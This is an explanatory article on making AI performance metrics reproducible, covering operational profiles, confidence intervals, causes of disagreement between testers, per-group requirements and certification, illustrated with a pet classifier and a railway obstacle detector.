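# Reproducible performance metrics for AI systems in uncertain environments

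## Why two competent testers can report different figures

A performance metric is a rule that turns test results into a number, such as the share of photographs that a classifier labels correctly or the share of obstacles that a train's camera system misses. Buyers, regulators and certifiers of AI systems rely on these numbers because nobody can tell how well a neural network will work by inspecting it. They can trust a number only if a second tester would get the same one. A second tester often gets a different number, and this can happen without either tester making a mistake.

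*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. Long use has shown that it gets 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs right. Its maker promises a customer in Germany 90% overall. The customer hires two experienced testers, and each collects 1,000 photographs. The first picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and can expect 855 + 85 = 940 correct answers, or 94%. The second picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and can expect 95 + 765 = 860, or 86%. Only the first figure meets the maker's promise. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and the classifier gets 90.7% right on that mix.

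Both testers counted correctly, but neither tested on cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany. They could have corrected their figures without taking more photographs, by scoring cats and dogs separately and weighting the two scores 4 to 3. Both would then have reported 90.7%, apart from random variation in their samples.

### The conditions behind a figure

Engineers call the conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain (ODD). For a self-driving car, the ODD covers things like weather, time of day and type of road; for the pet classifier, it is photographs of cats and dogs in Germany. The ODD does not specify how common each condition is. The probability of each kind of condition or input in actual use is called the operational profile. A sample of test cases is representative if each condition appears in the proportion given by the profile, or if the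 tester reweights the results to match it.

The demand for representative test cases, which Wiesbrock calls "genuinely new" with AI, already existed for ordinary software. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined the operational profile and told testers to pick cases in proportion to it. A decade later, the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) similarly described the population for a software test as all possible scenarios of use, each at its true frequency. The profile is now harder to write down. An open railway line has weather, curves, signals, animals and people, all of which depend on one another, so Wiesbrock builds probabilistic models of the ODD.

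Even the profile for pets is an estimate. *Der deutsche Heimtiermarkt 2025*, published by the German trade associations ZZF and IVH, reports 15.7 million cats and 10.0 million dogs, based on a survey of 5,000 households. Cats therefore make up 61% of the total, compared with 57% in Wiesbrock's ratio, which raises the expected accuracy from 90.7% to 91.1%. The shift is small, but the mix of pets in households differs from the mix in front of a camera, because cats often stay indoors and dogs go for walks. If a street camera recorded four dogs for every cat, the same classifier would score 87% and miss its target.

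Environmental uncertainty means not knowing which conditions a system will meet, or how often. Input uncertainty concerns what reaches the system in a given case, such as sensor noise, a blurred photograph, a question in unusual wording, or an animal that even a person could not identify. For the camera, the unknown ratio of dogs to cats is environmental uncertainty, while a wet lens creates input uncertainty.

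### Why one failure settles little

When conventional software fails a test, someone can find the faulty instructions and fix them. A neural network has no equivalent instructions to fix. Training adjusted its many parameters until it got as many training images right as possible, and nobody knows what most of those parameters mean individually. Developers can add examples and retrain, but that produces a different network, which may now fail on other images.

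Some errors will always remain. Wiesbrock mentions a well-known case in which a network labelled a panda as a gibbon, and argues that testers can probably always find such counterexamples. Users may still be content with a system that errs once in 10,000 cases. One failure disproves the claim that a system never misses an obstacle, but not the claim that it misses at most 1% of obstacles. To judge the second claim, a tester has to count failures over many cases that resemble those in actual use.

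### Accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility

A test that assesses quality by counting is a measurement, so established measurement terms apply to it. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines accuracy as "closeness of agreement between a test result and the true value". This definition describes the accuracy of the test. The accuracy of the system is the share of cases it gets right, which is the quantity the test measures, so an accurate test can show that a system is very inaccurate.

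ISO splits the accuracy of a test into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the long-run average of the results comes to the true value, and the gap between the two is the bias. Precision is how close the results come to one another, which depends on which test conditions stay fixed. Under repeatability conditions, one operator repeats the test on identical items with the same method and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the method and items stay the same, but the operators, equipment and facilities differ. ISO treats these as two extremes, with repeatability showing the least variation a tester should expect and reproducibility the most.

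In a hypothetical example, the maker of an obstacle detector for trains claims that it misses at most 1% of obstacles on a certain line, but it actually misses 2%. Tester A uses 10,000 images per run, all from clear days. Tester B uses only 200 images per run but draws them at random from the whole operational profile.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 0.37% | 0.44% | 0.39% | 0.40% | 2% |
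| Tester B | 0.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |

Tester A's test is repeatable but wrong. Repeating it will never reveal the error, because the images leave out fog and darkness every time. Tester B's test is right on average but hardly repeatable, as the detector passes in the first run and fails in the next two. B can fix this by using more images, but A has to change which images go into the test.

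If a second laboratory followed A's specification exactly, it would also get about 0.4%, and the figure would be reproducible but wrong. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit of a language-model evaluation by the people who ran it, makes the same distinction in its list of open questions, between whether a model's answer is stable and whether it is correct.

ISO wrote its definitions with gases, liquids and powders in mind, so applying them to AI systems takes some care. The standard covers results on a continuous scale and assumes that everyone measures an identical item. Two laboratories that each collect their own photographs seem to break that assumption. A sensible reading is that the item is one fixed version of the AI system, and drawing the photographs is part of the method. On this reading, the two pet testers had no common method, because nobody had told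 them what mix of photographs to use, so their different figures were not a failure of reproducibility.

Usage also varies between fields. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) uses "repeatability" to mean agreement between different parties testing at different times or places, which ISO calls reproducibility.

### What a confidence interval covers

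A test on a sample gives an estimate, and a confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for chance in the draw. Suppose many testers each drew their own random sample and each worked out a 95% interval. About 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. For rare failures Wiesbrock gives a simple formula. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ test cases failed, the 95% interval is about

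$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}/n}.$$

Tester B's third run had 4 misses in 200 images, so $\hat{p}$ is 2% and the interval runs from about 0% to 4%. That is too wide to confirm or refute a 1% claim. B's three results are compatible with one another, although they looked contradictory.

The first pet tester found failures in 6% of 1,000 photographs, which gives an accuracy interval of 92.5% to 95.5%. The second found a failure rate of 14%, which gives 83.7% to 88.3%. The intervals do not overlap, and neither contains 90.7%. The formula assumes that the cases were drawn at random from the population of interest. If they were not, collecting more cases in the same way narrows the interval around the wrong number.

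### Four causes of disagreement

**Different cases.** The pet testers disagreed because of the mix, but two testers with the same mix still draw different photographs. The effect can be large when failures are rare. Weng and colleagues report on repeated pairs of runs of a published program for testing automated vehicles. Both runs in a pair used the program's original code and tested the same driving system, but they often gave clearly different estimates of the risk.

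Giving every tester the same fixed set of questions removes this cause, but the results may not hold for other questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions, so two language models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

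Two teams that test the same case under different conditions will probably get different results. For example, they may place the same dummy on the same track, one at noon in July and the other at dusk in November rain. Weng and colleagues list wind speed and road friction among the disturbances that make robot tests vary in this way. The cases themselves can also vary with the conditions. Wiesbrock notes that fewer pedestrians are about on rainy days, so a team that tests only in the rain changes both the visibility and the number of people to detect.

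**Randomness in the system.** Some systems give different answers to the same input. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) ran 200 evaluation cases for language models five times each, with identical prompts and settings. All five runs agreed in at least half of the cases, and on average about 92% of runs matched the most common verdict for their case. A tester who ran each case only once would therefore sometimes have recorded a minority verdict.

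Some robots also give more repeatable results than others. Weng and colleagues tested two robots three times each, using a procedure adapted from an industrial standard for positioning. The UR10e, an industrial arm, had an average error of 0.017 mm in every trial, with almost no variation between trials. The average error of the G1, a humanoid robot, differed substantially from trial to trial. Weng and colleagues think this partly reflects a limit of the robot and partly suggests that a procedure made for factory arms does not suit a walking machine.

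**Different test procedures.** Two testers can run the same system on the same cases and get very different figures because their procedures differ. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports tests of a language model on unfamiliar puzzle games using two harnesses, the software that passes the games to the model and carries its moves back. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting. In the other, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6%. At medium effort, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%. OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, which matches the best run in the second harness. All of these figures are correct, but a reader can't work out the others from any one of them.

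Testers can also report different figures because they score responses differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combined the prompts of several benchmarks for harmful output with the scoring methods of the others, and found that the same responses from a model could look materially more or less safe depending on the scorer. How much the scorer mattered depended on the prompts. The scorers' ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.107 on prompts from StrongREJECT, whose makers had kept questions with specific, checkable answers, and 0.197 on prompts from HarmEval, whose makers had filtered for toxic wording.

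Smaller choices can also determine a result. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* re-examined its own ranking of eight model variants and found four further results that depended on undocumented choices. One such choice was how long to wait before counting a slow model as unavailable.

Biderman and colleagues, cited in *GYROval* (2026), divide the variance in language-model evaluation into three sources: the choice of questions, randomness between runs, and the set-up of prompts and scoring. These match three of the four causes. Their list omits conditions, presumably because conditions such as weather don't affect a text benchmark. The causes are not always easy to separate. According to *GYROval*, Mizrahi and colleagues found that in 15 of 25 benchmark tasks, some pairs of paraphrased prompts produced partly opposite rankings of the models. This variation is a matter of procedure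 if the tester picks one wording, but if real users word their questions in all these ways, it belongs to the operational profile and the test should sample it.

Testers who disagree can usually find the cause by changing one thing at a time. If they run the same cases twice in the same harness, any difference comes from randomness in the system or its equipment. If they then exchange test sets and the difference between their figures reverses, the cases or the conditions explain it. If the same laboratory still reports the higher figure, the procedure is the likely cause.

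### What a certifier needs

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines certification as attestation by a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. That body states that the product has been shown to meet specified requirements. If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Neither is a legal guarantee on its own.

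A certificate lets other people rely on a test without repeating it, which is reasonable only if repeating it would give them much the same figure. A certificate based on the first pet tester's 94% would in effect certify that tester's choice of photographs, and it would lose credibility when another laboratory reported 86%. If the result depends on the tester, a maker can also shop around for a tester who will report a favourable figure.

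For ordinary software, Musa and Ackerman proposed that a buyer check a supplier's claim with test runs drawn at random from an operational profile both have agreed on. Wiesbrock proposes much the same for AI, with a probabilistic model of the ODD as part of the requirements. Weng and colleagues add statistical methods that bring separate testers' results closer together. The pet classifier's customer had asked for 90% of camera images in Germany to be classified correctly but had not specified the mix of cats and dogs, so each tester could choose a different mix.

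## Stating the claim that the test must support

A testable claim must specify more than the mix of cats and dogs. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats the target population and the quantity of interest as part of the statistical method, because the same records can be used to answer different questions. The hypothetical obstacle detector for trains provides an example of a full claim.

| Part of the claim | Obstacle detector |
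|---|---|
| System version | Release 1.0 of the software, with fixed cameras and settings |
| Task | Report people, vehicles, large animals, trees and rocks on the track while they are at least 250 m away |
| Metric | Miss rate, the share of obstacles not reported in time |
| ODD and operational profile | One regional line, up to 80 km/h, day and night, visibility of at least 300 m, with each condition as common as it is on that line |
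| Unit of exposure | One approach to one obstacle in view at 250 m |
| Threshold | At most 1% |
| Confidence | 95% |

The maker claims that release 1.0 misses at most 1% of obstacles in this ODD, and a test has to show this with 95% confidence.

The claim names a release because any change to a model can make it better or worse. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) points out that developers can find out which only by running a new statistical test. For a language model, a name and version number may not be enough to identify the system. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing companies' AI systems, splits the system under test into eight components. The rules for requests to the system fix two of these, and the protocol treats a system as unidentified until both are fixed. A claim about a language model should also specify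 whether it concerns benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy.

The task includes a distance because a report that comes too late is useless. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) assumes that a train brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 652 m to stop from 130 km/h. At 80 km/h, the same formula gives 247 m. If the claim left out the distance, a detector that reported a person at 20 m would count as successful. Cases where a person steps onto the track 100 m ahead need a separate requirement, probably on reaction time.

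The unit is one approach to an obstacle, although many vision tests count single images. Tagiew criticises a common vision metric for scoring single images when a train takes a sequence of them as it nears an obstacle. A dark coat that is invisible in one image is probably invisible in the next, so misses are probably not independent. If they were, a detector that missed an obstacle in 10% of images would miss it in three consecutive images only 0.1% of the time. Nobody can convert a rate per image into a rate per approach without knowing how the misses cluster.

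A 95% confidence level means that a detector with a true miss rate above 1% will pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of having a true miss rate of 1% or less.

### Choosing the metric

In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) surveyed shared tasks, in which many research teams compete on one problem, and found that organisers often gave no convincing argument for their metric. This can make the ranking seem arbitrary. For the train, the choice of metric can determine whether a useless detector passes.

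Overall accuracy is a poor choice when obstacles are rare because it gives equal weight to each case, with or without an obstacle. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show that a rule that always answers "no" is 99% accurate if 1% of cases are positive. Similarly, if one image in 10,000 shows an obstacle, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

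Sensitivity is the share of real obstacles that the detector reports, so the miss rate is 100% minus the sensitivity. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It also depends on specificity, the share of obstacle-free cases that produce no alarm, and on prevalence, the share of cases that contain an obstacle. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and prevalence $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}.$$

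Baygin and colleagues hold sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% and change only the prevalence. The expected results for 10,000 images follow.

| Images with an obstacle | Obstacles reported | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 80% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 80% | 47.1% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 80 | 990 | 80% | 7.5% | 89.9% |
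| 10 | 8 | 999 | 80% | 0.8% | 90.0% |

The detector is the same in every row. A maker who tests it on a set where half the images show an obstacle could truthfully report a precision of 89%, yet on a line where one image in 1,000 shows an obstacle, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. Accuracy improves slightly as obstacles become rarer. Sensitivity stays fixed only because the example changes just the share of images that show an obstacle. If fog also became more common, sensitivity would probably fall too.

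The number of false alarms per hour is often easier to interpret than specificity. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a specificity of 99.9% means about 36 false alarms an hour. Tagiew notes that many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped, and that such stops cause jams and damage vehicles. He therefore proposes plotting false alarms per hour against the distance at which the system detects a chosen share of obstacles. Developers can usually improve one at the expense of the other by changing the alarm threshold.

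Misses per hour are less useful for judging the detector, because the rate halves on a line with half as many obstacles. A risk analyst needs this rate, however, because the risk to the public depends on how often trains meet obstacles as well as how often the detector misses them. Rates per kilometer also depend on speed. One false alarm per 1,000 hours is one per 80,000 km at 80 km/h, but one per 40,000 km at 40 km/h.

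A cost-weighted loss combines both kinds of error in one figure. Suppose trains meet one obstacle per 1,000 hours. Detector X misses 1% of obstacles and causes one false stop per 1,000 hours, while detector Y misses 0.5% and causes five. If a miss counts as much as 500 false stops, the expected loss per 1,000 hours is equivalent to 6 false stops for X and 7.5 for Y. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false stops, the totals are 11 and 10, so Y is better. A cost-weighted figure therefore needs its weights reported with it, and people who disagree about the weights may disagree about the ranking.

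### A requirement for each group

All of these metrics average over the operational profile, and an average can be acceptable while one group of people fares badly. Wiesbrock gives an example in which a system may miss at most one person on the track in $10^8$. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of $10^{-10}$ and dark-skinned people at $2 \times 10^{-8}$. If both groups are equally common, the average is

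$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(10^{-10} + 2 \times 10^{-8}\right) = 1.005 \times 10^{-8}.$$

Wiesbrock rounds this to $10^{-8}$ and counts the requirement as met. The unrounded figure is half a percent over the limit, but a rate of $1.99 \times 10^{-8}$ for dark-skinned people would bring it exactly to the limit. The system misses dark-skinned people about twice as often as the requirement allows and 200 times as often as light-skinned people.

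Wiesbrock's remedy is to apply the limit of $10^{-8}$ to each group separately. The tester fixes the skin colour in the model of the ODD and draws everything else, such as weather and light, using that group's probabilities. The system in the example then fails to meet the limit.

Stricter or more specific claims require more test cases. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles has a probability of $0.99^n$ of passing $n$ random cases without a miss, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So 299 cases without a miss are enough to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the detector misses less than 1% of obstacles. For a limit of $10^{-8}$, the number is about 300 million. Two groups with separate requirements need twice as many cases. Three kinds of light, four of weather and five of obstacle make 60 combinations, which require 17,940 cases at 299 each. If one of these combinations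 accounts for 0.5% of obstacles, a tester who draws at random from the whole profile would need about 59,800 cases to get 299 of that kind, so sampling the combination directly takes far fewer cases.

More groups also make it harder for a good detector to pass. A detector that misses 0.1% of obstacles has a 74% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. If it must do so in all four groups, the chance falls to 30%. Testers can reduce this risk by using more cases and allowing a few misses.

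Simple pooling of the groups requires fewer cases, but the resulting average can hide a group that fails a safety limit. According to *SureMap* (2024), a separate estimate for each group is unbiased but can be poor when the group is small, while a single pooled estimate varies less but is generally biased.

Comparisons between groups also need a suitable metric. Using *meval*, a statistical toolbox for such comparisons, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found that a skin lesion classifier's accuracy differed significantly between patient groups, apparently mainly because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others. The groups did not differ significantly in AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. AUROC was less informative for chest X-rays. It did not differ significantly between racial groups, but at the decision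 threshold used, the model wrongly labelled ill patients as having no finding more often in some groups than in others.

Separate requirements cover only the groups that someone has thought of. Suppose fallen trees make up 0.8% of obstacles, and the train detector misses all of them but only 0.2% of other obstacles. Its overall miss rate is 0.998%, which meets the claim. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes how to estimate performance on the worst-affected part of the population without naming that part in advance, though the estimate still depends on which attributes the tester has recorded.

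### Functional trustworthiness

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has built an audit catalogue around claims of this kind. It began work with the Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presents a first version for low-criticality uses, and *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current one. The catalogue's central idea is functional trustworthiness, which Nessler and colleagues set out in 2023. It consists of a statistically defined application domain, risk-based minimum performance requirements, and a statistical test on independently sampled data.

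The domain definition describes the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs, and how to draw a random case. Schweighofer and colleagues explain why a sampling rule is needed, using the example of a system that detects scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If inspectors draw parts at random from production, the system can reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If they draw equal numbers of each colour, the system must get at least 60% of the red parts right to reach 80% accuracy.

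The test then has to show that a good result is unlikely to be luck. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the system gets 94 of 100 cases right. A system that was only 90% accurate would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, so the evidence is too weak at the usual 5% level. With 188 correct out of 200, the observed accuracy is the same but the probability falls to 3.2%, and the system passes. Failing the test doesn't prove that a system is inadequate, since the sample may have been too small. When several requirements are tested on the same data, the catalogue limits the chance of any false pass, for example by dividing the 5% by the number of tests.

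Schweighofer and colleagues also list typical mistakes from their audits, but don't say how common each one was. Some concerned the domain, such as a system trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended for all of Europe. In other cases, developers had applied filters to ordinary images to imitate certain operating conditions, so neither the training data nor the test data included the real conditions.

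Other mistakes let information from the test data leak into training. Developers had put images from one video sequence into both the training and test sets, or had normalised the data and selected features before splitting it. Schweighofer and colleagues compare this with a pneumonia detector whose developers first split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at random. Images of the same patient appeared in both sets, so the model could recognise patients instead of disease. Performance fell once the developers kept each patient's images in the same set. The train detector would have the same problem if frames from one approach appeared in both sets.

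The auditors also met developers who reported accuracy without precision or recall (sensitivity), used test sets that were too small, or ignored systematic weaknesses in rare cases because the overall score looked good enough.

These findings come from a company that sells the certificates, and outsiders cannot easily check them. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the full catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it directly. The scheme is not accredited, and according to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* page, certification is limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The method also relies on a written domain definition, which two people may read differently. Schweighofer and colleagues appeal to the understanding of an "average informed user", a legal concept, but two laboratories could still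 disagree about what counts as light fog.

### Who sets the threshold

Nessler and colleagues argue that the threshold must come from a risk analysis of the specific use. They say that the probability of a failure is a given in classical engineering, whereas for a trained model it is a target that developers choose and then have to meet. Tagiew cites targets for European railways of less than $10^{-7}$ per hour for an accident with one death and less than $10^{-9}$ for one with several. Suppose trains on the example line meet a person on the track once in 10,000 hours. If the detector misses 1% of these people and every miss is fatal, there will be $10^{-6}$ deaths per hour. The 1% threshold would therefore be ten times too lenient, even if every person the detector reported escaped.

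Another option is to compare the system with the driver it replaces. EU rail rules accept a risk on any of three grounds: compliance with codes of practice, comparison with a similar system, or an explicit risk estimate. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that a human driver can serve as the similar system. This standard may be lower than people expect. Tagiew and Balaji cite accident data from one European region in which drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions.

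Those figures can't be turned directly into a miss rate, because a driver may see an obstacle and still be unable to stop. Tagiew and Balaji also present 711 measurements from 43 drivers in simulators, with reaction times and distances, but the cleaned data do not record how many obstacles the drivers missed. Until someone measures how many obstacles drivers miss, a regulator can more easily use human performance to set a limit on detection distance or reaction time than on misses.

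Some evaluation frameworks leave the criteria to the organisation that will use the system. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) builds each assessment from an organisation's objectives, and *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) has stakeholders define what matters where the system will operate. This makes sense when a company chooses an office assistant, because the company suffers most of the harm from a bad choice. Schweighofer and colleagues similarly tie the strictness of the test to the residual risk that developers are willing to bear. For a train, much of that risk falls on people at level crossings, who neither built nor bought the detector, so a public authority has a better claim to set the limit.

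### One number or several

A common objection to certifying a threshold is that no single number captures what matters. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) cites HELM, an evaluation of language models that reports results for several scenarios and qualities instead of one narrow accuracy figure. Fairness is a clear example. One common definition requires a system to give favourable decisions at the same rate in every group, while another requires equal rates only among the qualified people in each group. Schweighofer and colleagues note that a system generally cannot satisfy both, and they advise against reducing fairness to a single metric.

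But a certifier has to say yes or no, and a long list of figures lets a maker advertise whichever ones turned out well. Sutariya and Petersen similarly warn that analysts who choose which groups to test after seeing the results will find differences that are due to chance. A practical solution is for the maker and certifier to agree before the test on a short list of requirements, each with a threshold. For the train detector, the list might limit misses to 1% overall and in each named group, and false stops to one per 1,000 hours. The tester can still publish the miss rate for each condition, so that the operator of a foggier line can reweight the results for its own profile.

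## Describing the conditions of use and how often each occurs

The maker of the train detector claims that it misses at most 1% of obstacles when conditions occur as often as they do on the line, so a tester has to find out how often each condition occurs. Suppose that every approach to an obstacle happens in one of three conditions: dry daylight ("day"), rain in daylight ("rain") or darkness in any weather ("night"). Suppose also that the detector's true miss rates are 0.2% by day, 1% in rain and 4% at night.

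| | Day | Rain | Night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares on the line | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.74% |
| Equal numbers of tests | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.73% |
| Shares on the line if night is twice as common | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.12% |

The figure in the top row is 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.74%, which meets the claim. A tester who runs equal numbers of tests in each condition gets 1.73% and wrongly rejects the detector. If night actually makes up 20% of approaches, the same detector does not meet the claim.

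### From telephone calls to railway lines

Operational profiles began as lists of what people do with a program. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, explained how to build one and used it to decide where to spend effort. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when complete, such as processing a fax call. If a deadline cuts testing short, testers who follow the profile will already have tested the most-used operations the most. Musa (1999) gives the example of Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service in which answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager have a probability of 0.18.

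Fone Follower's designers could list every operation because they had built them all. A railway system also has to handle things nobody designed, such as weather and deer. The operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry, therefore describes the world outside the system. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) divides the ODD into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists parameters and their ranges, such as an aircraft's altitude. The ontology describes how the parameters affect one another, for example how a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed.

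Wiesbrock adds frequencies in what he calls a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which gives a probability for every combination of conditions. He uses it to describe a railway line, much as Musa used a table to describe Fone Follower, but the railway has far more combinations, and most of the method is designed to handle them.

### Listing conditions and dividing them into classes

One way to list the conditions is to start from what could go wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They first list the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and note which parts of the environment each ability depends on. They then take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its causes in a fault tree, a diagram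 that breaks an event down into the events that can cause it. The lowest level of the tree contains measurable conditions. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun, the car's speed and the curves of the road. Braking depends on speed and on whether the surface is wet, snowy or sandy. The list for the train detector would leave out the braking conditions because the claim covers only detection.

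The next step is to divide each attribute into classes with numerical limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance classify rain as light below 0.25 cm per hour, moderate up to 0.77 cm per hour and heavy above that. They divide fog into five classes by visibility, with limits at 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 m. Numerical limits avoid disputes over what counts as light fog, because any laboratory can measure visibility. The train's ODD requires a visibility of at least 300 m, which falls between the 244 and 805 m limits, so a tester would have to split that class.

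Developers can also learn the ODD's limits from simulations. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees to turn recorded runs into if-then rules that separate conditions inside the ODD from those outside it. People still need to review the rules. For example, under certain light, fog and sun conditions, one published rule excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, but the next allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same conditions if the rain value is at most 1.84.

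Every situation must fall into exactly one combination of classes. This is why "night" in the example includes rainy nights. If a rainy night counted as both rain and night, the shares would add up to more than 100%.

### When to stop subdividing

A tester could divide night further into lit stations and dark open track, then by moonlight, then by the colour of a person's coat. Testers of ordinary software stop dividing when any value in a class should give the same test result. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, give the example of a car's brakes. If 30 to 80 km/h is one class, a test at 35 km/h should give the same result as one at 72 km/h.

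A neural network can get one image right and a very similar one wrong, so Wiesbrock and Großmann let results within a class differ as long as every case in it has the same probability of failure. Wiesbrock calls this the uniformity hypothesis and stops subdividing a class once it holds.

Suppose the detector misses 1% of obstacles in lit stations at night and 7% on dark open track, and the two settings are equally common. The average for night is then 4%, as in the table. A tester who collects night images only in stations would measure 1% for night and 0.44% overall. If the specification lists stations and open track as separate classes, the tester has to cover both. Drawing cases at random from all night approaches would also give the right average without the extra classes, so listing them separately matters most when testers pick cases by hand or reuse old ones.

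The rule is hard to apply because it depends on failure rates that nobody knows before the test. Wiesbrock concedes that systematic refinement is hardly possible with realistic resources and recommends making the model as fine as practicable. But each extra class needs its own test cases. A reasonable compromise is to sort existing results by a new attribute, such as street lighting, and split the class only if the miss rates clearly differ.

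### Assigning probabilities

Wiesbrock first assigns probabilities to each attribute without considering the others. These are called marginal distributions. Each season gets 25%, and weather services can supply the share of foggy or rainy days. For wind speed in Germany, the modeller enters a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for such data. Software then calculates the shares of strong and weak wind from the limits set for each class, and recalculates them if someone changes a limit.

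Published statistics often use a different unit from the claim. Weather services count hours or days and timetables give kilometers, but the claim for the train detector is about approaches to obstacles. Suppose trains run 10% of their distance at night, and obstacles are twice as common per kilometer at night as at other times. Night then accounts for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, of approaches. If day and rain approaches stay in the ratio 7 to 2, the overall miss rate is 1.04% instead of 0.74%, and the detector fails.

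### Conditions that depend on one another

Marginal distributions do not determine how often conditions occur together. Suppose 5% of approaches are in fog and 10% are in darkness. If fog and darkness are independent, 0.5% of approaches are in both. If fog forms only at night, 5% are in both. A detector that misses 20% of obstacles in dark fog would miss 0.1% of all obstacles because of dark fog in the first case and 1% in the second.

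The usual tool for such dependencies is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each condition to the conditions that depend on it. Each condition has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the conditions it depends on. These tables soon become unmanageable. Wiesbrock's weather examples use four seasons, seven times of day, and five classes of temperature. If temperature depends on season and time of day, its table has 28 rows of five probabilities. Each row must add up to 100%, so only four of its probabilities have to be found, or 112 in total. Few weather records would supply all of them, and splitting "morning" into two classes adds rows to this table and every other table that depends on the time of day. With four classes each for wind, rainfall and visibility as well, there are 8,960 combinations of weather conditions.

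In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller instead enters 22 numbers to give the marginal distributions of the same six attributes, and briefly describes each dependency. Software then looks for a joint distribution that fits both the marginals and the descriptions. There are two main kinds of description.

**Logical dependencies** rule out combinations such as snow in warm weather. Suppose it is cold on 20% of approaches and snows on 5%. If the model treated temperature and snow as independent, 4% of the test cases would have snow in warm weather and only 1% would have it in the cold. With the rule, the software assigns all the snow to cold weather, so it snows on a quarter of cold approaches, and the overall shares of cold and snow stay the same. If the modeller had entered 25% for snow and 20% for cold, no joint distribution could match both figures and obey the rule. The software would return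 the closest fit, and the remaining snow in warm weather would be a sign that one of the inputs was wrong.

**Functional dependencies** describe a tendency. Temperature tends to rise until midday and then fall, which the modeller can sketch as a curve $F(t)$ over the time of day $t$. The software then looks for the joint distribution $p(t,T)$ that has the right marginals and keeps the temperature $T$ as close as possible to the curve, by minimising

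$$\sum_{t,T} |T - F(t)|\, p(t,T).$$

This is a transport problem, which Wiesbrock explains with bakeries that must deliver all their bread to shops at the lowest cost. Each bakery's output and each shop's needs are fixed, like the marginals, and the planner decides only how much bread each bakery sends to each shop.

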